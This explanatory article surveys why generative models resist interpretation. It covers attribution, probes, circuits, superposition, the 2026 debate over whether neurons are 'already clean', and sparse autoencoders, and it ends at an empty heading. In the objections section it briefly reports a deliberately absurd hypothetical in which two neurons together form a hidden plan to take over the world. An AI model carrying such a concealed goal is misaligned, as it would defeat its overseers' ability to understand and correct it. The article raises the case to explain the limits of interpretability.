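# Why large generative models are hard to interpret

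## What would it mean to explain a generative model's output?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a large collection of existing examples. Chat assistants run on large language models, which write text, while many image generators are diffusion models. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such networks arrive at their outputs. Anyone with a copy of a model can read every number in it, but the people who built it usually cannot say why it wrote one sentence rather than another.

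### How a prompt becomes text or a picture

Most large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they process text. The program splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to.

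A layer has two parts. In the attention part, several attention heads compare the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, turn the comparison into weights that add up to one, and add a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. In the feedforward part, many neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and puts it through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation, and it determines how much of the neuron's own output vector goes back into the stream. (Researchers use "activation" for any number that a unit inside the network takes on while it processes an input.)

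After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A sampling program picks a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again. A particular word may therefore be partly the result of a random draw, so an explanation of the output needs to explain the probabilities behind that draw.

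The sizes are public for some models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two freely downloadable models has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 36 layers with 64 attention heads each, and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per position. It has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion of them for any one token, because a small routing network selects four of the 128 "experts" that make up each feedforward block.

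In diffusion models, by contrast, one process gradually adds random noise to real images until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse it (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Each pass, or denoising step, removes some of the noise, and coarse structure appears before fine detail. An extra guidance term can steer the result towards what the user asked for. The same method works for audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026).

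### Why full access is not yet an explanation

No designer chose the values of the parameters or decided what any of them should stand for. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers start with random values and have the model predict the next word of a text. A separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word a little more likely, and this process repeats trillions of times.

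In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative models with ordinary software. A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. A programmer can find the code for that feature, and its variables may have sensible names. There is no such code to find when a language model summarises a financial document.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard interpretability as being in a strange position for a science. Researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments on it perfectly, and change any number in it at any moment, which few biologists can do with what they study. But interpretability researchers cannot read the variables that the computation uses directly from those numbers. They have to guess at the variables and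 test their guesses, much as physicists once posited particles they could not see. Collecting more data does not by itself identify the variables. Recording the residual stream of the larger gpt-oss model after every layer, for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, yields about 104 million unlabeled numbers.

We also cannot safely assume that the network does what a person would do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which nine plus five makes two. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

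### Three questions behind one "why"

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". Someone who asks why may want to know which parts of the question affected the answer, what information the network represented along the way, or what mechanism turned the question into the answer. Researchers use different tools to study these three things, and people can easily mistake a finding about one for an explanation of another.

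An attribution scores how much each part of an input, or each component of the network, contributed to an output. In the simplest version, a researcher deletes the word "Dallas", runs the model again, and uses the drop in the probability of "Austin" as the word's score. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the input vectors.

Deleting one word at a time can give a misleading measure of the influence of words that act together. The Shapley value, from game theory, treats the words as players who jointly produce a result. Each word's value is the average change in the result when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added.

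Suppose a film review classifier uses only the words "not" and "bad". It gives a positive review a probability of 0.5 if neither word is present, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.7 for both. Adding "not" first lowers the probability by 0.1, while adding it after "bad" raises it by 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The value for "bad" is −0.05, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.2. Thirty words have over a billion combinations, so practical versions of the method use estimates. Even the exact values don't explain how the classifier came to treat "not bad" as praise.

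The standard tool for studying what a model's internals represent is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the model's activations. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, researchers give the model positive and negative sentences, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about sentiment. The direction along which it separates the groups may then correspond to a feature, which is a property of the input or of the planned output that the network represents.

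*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is a correlational method. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the pattern of activations it finds is only a candidate representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who take their criteria from earlier work by Harding, also require that removing the information makes the model perform worse, and that inserting it where it does not belong makes the model more likely to mistake the input for something it is not.

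Explaining the mechanism requires intervening in the network. An ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. For example, researchers might set one attention head's output to zero, ask about Dallas again, and check whether "Austin" is still the top answer. They use many such tests to try to isolate a circuit, which is usually defined, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for a given behaviour. A sparse subgraph is a small subset of the model's components and connections. Amodei describes such a circuit for the Dallas question, in which a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

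OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a more detailed example. The researchers trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then studied how one model closes a string of text in Python code. A string must end with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task uses five channels of the residual stream, two neurons in the earliest layer and one attention operation in a later layer. The neurons' outputs encode that a quotation mark has occurred and which type it was. The attention operation then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's connections.

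That explanation is unusually complete, but it covers one of the simplest things a language model does. OpenAI says that large parts of the computation in these small models remain uninterpreted. The technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, adds that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable remains a challenge.

The Dallas question also shows how much the answers can differ. One model might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, while another first works out that Dallas is in Texas. An attribution could give "Dallas" the same high score in both. A probe might well detect "Texas" in the activations of both, since Dallas and Texas occur together so often in text, even if the memorising model doesn't use it. Telling the models apart requires finding the mechanism. The mechanism would also explain more than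 one answer, since a model that works out the state first can presumably do the same for Chicago. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the question of why a model made one particular decision from the question of how it solves a general class of problems, and call work on the second question "mechanistic interpretability".

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can be wrong without its reader being able to tell. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore insist on separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. If that explanation is persuasive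 but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

An explanation can help people use a model without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though every highlight is a false claim about what the model relied on. Expert opinion can't settle whether an explanation is accurate either, because anyone able to see that it matched the model would already understand the model. Since every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong for some inputs, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is to the model than simply judge it faithful or unfaithful.

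Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for one kind of explanation. To count as mechanistic, in their definition, an explanation must be:

- model-level, so that it concerns the network and its output probabilities, without the sampling program or other tools around it;
- ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic, with an unbroken chain from cause to effect;
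- falsifiable, so that an experiment could prove it wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. For example, the explanation that the small transformer does clock arithmetic by adding the numbers, dividing and keeping the remainder would predict its correct answers perfectly, but it would still be wrong, because the network uses Fourier transforms.

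It is not known whether large models can be explained in this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the search for such explanations depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They add that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose, since roughly steering a model requires less than guaranteeing its safety. How to measure an explanation's faithfulness is also unsettled. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) the verdicts can vary across tasks and models.

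### Ten rules against a trillion parameters

Most people expect an explanation to be something like a decision tree, a model that reaches its result through a series of explicit tests. A bank, for example, might decide on mortgages with ten rules about income, savings and missed payments. A clerk could then explain a refusal by reading out the three or four rules that applied. The applicant would learn which facts mattered, what each step tested, how the steps led to the refusal, and what would have changed it. The explanation would be faithful because the bank used those same rules to make the decision.

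The same application could instead go to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 61 layers, a main vector of 7,168 numbers per position and 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The clerk could in principle read out this calculation too, and the account would be faithful. But at one multiplication per active parameter and one multiplication per second, reading out the calculation for a single token would take about 1,550 years.

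The network is hard to explain partly because of its size, but also because the numbers inside it don't correspond to anything that anyone has named. A decision tree with a million rules would be tedious to follow, but each rule would still be about an income or a missed payment. Amodei notes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, and that opacity is a legal barrier to using such models for them.

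A generative model's output is hard to explain for three reasons. First, each concept involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Second, many of the available methods identify what correlates with an output without establishing what caused it. Third, engineers increasingly combine models, for example by joining text and image models or feeding one model's output into another, and separate explanations of the parts may not add up to an explanation of the whole.

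## Why can't the neurons be read one at a time?

The obvious way to read a network is to compile a dictionary of its neurons. For each neuron, a researcher would find the inputs that activate it strongly and write down what they have in common. Anyone could then explain an output by looking up the active neurons. Much of the field came to believe that such a dictionary was impossible, because so many neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026, and researchers have been arguing about it since.

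### One concept, many neurons

In a distributed representation, each concept involves many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart set out this idea in their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*. If each unit stood for one concept, ten units could represent only ten concepts. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, so a network that gives each concept its own pattern can represent far more concepts.

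This efficiency has a drawback, which the chapter illustrates with a scheme called coarse coding. Suppose a network has to record where a dot lies on a sheet of paper, and each unit turns on when the dot falls inside its large circle. No single unit locates the dot precisely, but the dot must lie where the circles of all the active units overlap, which can be a very small area. If several dots are close together, many units turn on at once, and the pattern no longer determines where the dots are. The scheme is therefore efficient only when the things it records are few and widely spaced.

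A neuron that takes part in many concepts can still be easy to understand. One that responded to fur, for example, would be active for cats, dogs and bears. Polysemantic neurons are harder to understand because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Researchers have two main ways of investigating such a neuron, both of which appear in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*. They can find the images in a dataset that activate it most, or they can generate an image by adjusting the pixels step by step to increase the activation.

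A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what are polysemantic neurons*, explains why researchers thought the neuron was not detecting something cats and cars have in common. If it detected sleekness, for example, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the post, researchers ran experiments of this kind on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars activated them.

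*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector in one layer seemed to spread its output over dog detectors in the next. Olah and Cammarata inferred from this that the network was storing "car" in neurons it also used for other features, in a way that let later neurons recover it, and they called this superposition.

### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built a network small enough to show how superposition could arise. It takes a list of feature values, x, and compresses it into a shorter list of numbers, h = Wx. Each column of the matrix W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature, so h is the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value. The network then tries to recover the original list as

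ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction. The bias, b, adds one adjustable number per feature and can act as a threshold. ReLU then turns negative results into zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring the output as close to x as possible, and errors on important features count for more.

What the network learned depended on sparsity, or how rarely each feature occurs. The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When every feature was always present, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

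Networks use superposition because of a trade-off between two kinds of error. If a feature is present with probability p, a network that ignores it makes an error with probability p. A network that stores the feature in superposition with others makes its worst errors when two features occur together, which happens with probability p² for any given pair. At p = 0.1, this is one time in a hundred instead of one in ten. Superposition depends on the ReLU, which can remove the small false readings that a single active feature causes in the others. Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear version of the network did not use superposition.

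If two directions are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between them is zero, and reading one picks up nothing from the other. The residual stream of the larger gpt-oss model has 2,880 dimensions, so it has room for 2,880 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other. It has room for far more if the network can tolerate cosines between −0.1 and 0.1, which means angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. In a space this large, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. By a standard bound from geometry, each direction the network uses rules out at most about 1.1 millionths of all possible directions, so there is room for another until it has used nearly 900,000.

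If the directions are random, each active feature typically causes a false reading of about 0.019 in every other feature because their directions overlap slightly. These errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of active features, reaching about 0.19 for a hundred features at full strength and 0.59 for a thousand. A model may therefore be able to store a very large number of features, but it can only use a small share of them at once without confusing them.

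### Five features in two numbers

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the pentagon with concepts such as "dog", "apple" and "heart"; adding "boat" and "lamp" makes five. If the five directions are 72 degrees apart, in that order, and each has a length of 1, the overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features two steps apart. Setting every bias to −0.309 cancels the overlap between neighbours.

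If only "dog" is present, with a value of 1, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours, "apple" and "lamp", get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. "Heart" and "boat" get negative totals, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network therefore recovers the right feature, but with too low a value.

If "dog" and "heart" are present together, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU sets to zero. "Apple", which lies between them, gets 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309, even though it isn't present.

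| Present in the input | dog | apple | heart | boat | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog and apple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog and heart | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If features can take any value between 0 and 1, no readout can fix this. Adding the "dog" and "heart" directions gives an arrow of length 0.618 that points exactly along "apple", so the stored numbers are the same as those for "apple" alone at a value of 0.618. How much this matters depends on how often such pairs occur. If the five features occur independently, each with probability p, then inputs with exactly one feature outnumber inputs with exactly two non-adjacent features by (1 − p)/p to 1. That ratio is 9 to 1 when p is 10%, and 99 to 1 when p is 1%.

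The example also shows why reading one unit at a time fails. With "dog" pointing along the first axis, the first stored number is 1 for "dog", 0.309 for both "apple" and "lamp", and −0.809 for both "heart" and "boat". A researcher who watched only that number would see a nonzero value for all five concepts and could not tell "apple" from "lamp" or "heart" from "boat". Both numbers are needed to tell all five concepts apart, and neither number has a meaning of its own.

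### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic even in a network that doesn't use superposition. Suppose a network has two units and only two features, "cat" and "car". It stores "cat" as 0.707 on both units, and "car" as 0.707 on the first unit and −0.707 on the second. These directions are at right angles, so a later layer can recover both features perfectly, even when they occur together. The first unit responds equally to cats and cars, although there are no more features than dimensions, because the network stores its features along directions that don't line up with its units.

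The choice of test data can also mislead the observer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an early language model from Google. They found that a neuron could appear to encode one simple concept when they looked at the sentences that activated it most in one collection of text, and a different concept when they used another collection. They attributed the illusion partly to the shape of BERT's activation space and partly to the fact that any common collection of text covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. Similarly, an image model's neuron that responded to V shapes could look like a cat-face detector to someone testing it on pet photographs, and like a car detector to someone testing it on street photographs.

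### Labelling neurons automatically

GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons, far too many to examine by hand. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to examine them instead. They gave GPT-4 text excerpts with one neuron's activation on every token, and it wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. From that description alone, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The more closely the predictions tracked the real activations, the higher the description scored. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7 out of 1 and counted as interpretable.

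A low score doesn't identify the cause. The neuron might respond to a jumble of unrelated things, but GPT-4 might also have described a sensible neuron badly, or made poor predictions from a good description. Still, the result fitted what others were finding. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a human rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron got 0, which according to Cammarata meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Many researchers turned away from neurons and began to use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few cleaner features.

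### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reexamined the images for the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces do too, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. The Effective Altruism Forum post described the same test for sleekness, but this time the other pointed things did activate the neuron. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

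He thinks that most of the remaining mixed neurons come from a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things as well during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it a random mixture. The idea goes back to his earlier work at OpenAI on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One CLIP neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and drawings of Spider-Man. The researchers found most of the neurons they examined in one version of the model easy to interpret.

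*I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, describes another case. Cammarata had found a neuron in a large language model that mostly fired on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" in both.

A determined reader can find something in common among almost any set of objects, so persuasive stories like these need testing. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then explains that Italy produces all of them. A researcher who thinks of "Italy" only after seeing the list has proposed a hypothesis. To test it, the researcher would have to predict how the neuron responds to Italian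 things that weren't on the list, and to similar things from France.

Cammarata blames the messy last layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture, which he says overloaded them. He trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had found almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the smallest versions should have the most jumbled neurons. Cammarata says they have broader neurons instead, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is his best evidence against superposition, but he and his colleagues judged which neurons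 were easy to interpret, and a network that sorts pictures into fixed categories probably needs far fewer concepts than a language model.

He has also withdrawn his interpretation of the car-and-dog circuit. Superposition requires some later part of the network to recover the stored feature, as the Wᵀ step does in the toy model, and he now says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the supposed combination of dog neurons. He knows of no other published circuit that shows this kind of recovery. That weakens the original evidence from real networks, but the toy model still shows that superposition can happen when features are sparse.

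Even if each neuron represented exactly one feature, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. GPT-2 XL's neurons write to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, and there are 192 neurons for every dimension. Their output vectors therefore couldn't all be perpendicular, and the stream would still have to carry overlapping signals.

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues reached a conclusion between the two positions. They looked for pairs of features that people would consider unrelated but that interfere with each other inside two small language models, and used these pairs to design interventions on prompts, tokens, features and neurons. The interventions predictably shifted the next-word probabilities of much larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, without access to those models' internals. If each network had packed its features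 together at random, the interference would have no reason to carry over. The overlaps therefore seem to follow some shared logic, as Cammarata would expect, but the researchers say this logic is not yet fully intelligible.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most widely repeated numbers come from preliminary audits of language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model, have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second audit, in which about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning.

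Neither figure is comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, and thezvi writes that there was no "apples-to-apples jump" from 1.7% to 90%. The 2023 figure counted neurons for which an automatic description predicted the activations well. The new figures count neurons, or poles, whose activations an investigator using modern AI tools judges to have one main theme. A neuron can easily meet the new standard but not the old one, for instance if its theme is clear but nobody can predict which of a hundred sentences on that theme will activate it most.

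The Qwen figure also comes from a much newer and larger model, and it counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which works as a gate, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated meaning when negative would count as two clean poles, though a dictionary would need two entries for it. The GPT-2 XL audit at least uses the same model as the 2023 project. With a sample of 500, chance alone could move the 70% by about four percentage points either way, which is much smaller than the effect of changing what counts as "one meaning".

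Cammarata says much of this himself. In a footnote he explains that the score depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what the auditor counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. He thinks the exact number matters little, and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

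### Objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly about words, since "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning only if a shared history is enough to unite them. Cammarata, quoted in Hyperdimensional, responds that whether a neuron has one meaning is "almost the wrong question". He would rather ask which signals a neuron lets through and which it blocks.

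Nanda's other worry, which doesn't depend on definitions, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times. The article gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. The descriptions of both neurons would be correct, but neither would include the plan. Cammarata offers a reply of sorts in the essay. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved clue constrains the others, and argues that explaining a whole network may therefore be easier than explaining one part of it. He suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, but labels the suggestion highly speculative.

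According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since a short label for a neuron explains very little about how the network uses it.

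Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability and would benefit if customers believed that models are readable. IBTimes UK gives its February 2026 valuation as $1.25 billion. Some of the warmest praise for the essay came from employees of OpenAI, which had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. These interests are a reason to give more weight to checks by people outside the company.

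### What the follow-up tests found

Goodfire published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that, like the larger gpt-oss model, uses a router to pick a few blocks of neurons for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks to zero on every pass, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and sorted these roles into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

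They also tested whether descriptions of neurons predict anything, as the Italian example requires. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a separate model used to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles whatever activates a particular neuron. Passages that resemble it but don't activate the neuron would be harder to rule out. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with values simulated from its description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

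Tigges and colleagues claim less than the essay's title does. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that the team's descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short text can capture. This partly answers Nanda's complaint about definitions, because a description now has to predict behaviour, not just sound coherent.

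Two weeks later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), a fellow and a researcher at Anthropic, asked what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation and reversed if the activation is negative. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in prompts about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in prompts about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the prompts that make it fire, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

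Their results on facts are less encouraging for reading neurons one at a time. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. These findings weaken only the half of the 1986 definition of a distributed representation that says each neuron takes part in many concepts. A neuron may take part in fewer unrelated concepts than researchers had believed, but a fact still involves many neurons.

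Individual neurons have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct outside check of Goodfire's measurements so far. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so larger models are sparser in relative terms. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number rose with size in all four families of conventional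 (not mixture-of-experts) models in the study, by factors of between 1.4 and 20.5.

The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8% leaves out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared block of neurons that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With that block counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. The model needs 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them.

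inneratom-ai has promised a separate test of the 90% claim but had not published it by late November 2026. Even if the claim holds up, the Gemma result limits what a dictionary of neurons could do. Someone who had a correct entry for every neuron in the largest model would need to consult about 286,000 of them to account for one token, and would then still have to work out how they combined.

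## Can the mixed representations be separated into clean features?

For about three years before Cammarata's essay, most researchers who wanted a readable network tried to compile a dictionary of features instead of neurons. In this approach, a feature is a direction in activation space that can span many neurons. Researchers don't know these directions in advance, so they use a sparse autoencoder to find them.

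### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran text through a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, and collected 8 billion activation vectors, each a list of 512 numbers. They then trained an autoencoder to rebuild each vector, x, from a small number of parts.

Its first half, the encoder, converts x into a list of feature activations, f, which is usually much longer:

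f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Each row of the matrix Wₑ is a detector for one feature and takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. The vector b removes a fixed baseline, and bₑ and ReLU work as a threshold, as they did in the toy model of superposition. The second half, the decoder, then adds the active features back together:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

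loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

In the toy model's pentagon, the vector for "dog" alone was (1, 0). A dictionary of all five directions can rebuild that vector exactly by setting "dog" to 1, or by setting "apple" and "lamp" to 1.618 each and "dog" to zero. The penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours an encoder that activates only "dog". When "dog" and "heart" occur together, however, the penalty favours the wrong answer, because "apple" alone can rebuild their combined vector with a smaller penalty than the true pair.

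Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network with clean neurons from the start, even allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but still got neurons that responded to unrelated things. They explain why using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can predict that word perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next word therefore favors the mixed neuron. The squared error in the autoencoder's loss does not necessarily create the same pressure.

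### From one layer to commercial models

The first results were very good. In the 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues focused on, the median feature scored 12 on the 14-point interpretability scale, compared with 0 for the median neuron. Some features responded specifically to Arabic script or DNA sequences, which no single neuron did.

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest dictionary had 34 million entries. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

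Both papers showed that the method could work on a large model, which had been in doubt. They also included the first measurements of how much it missed.

### What the dictionary leaves out

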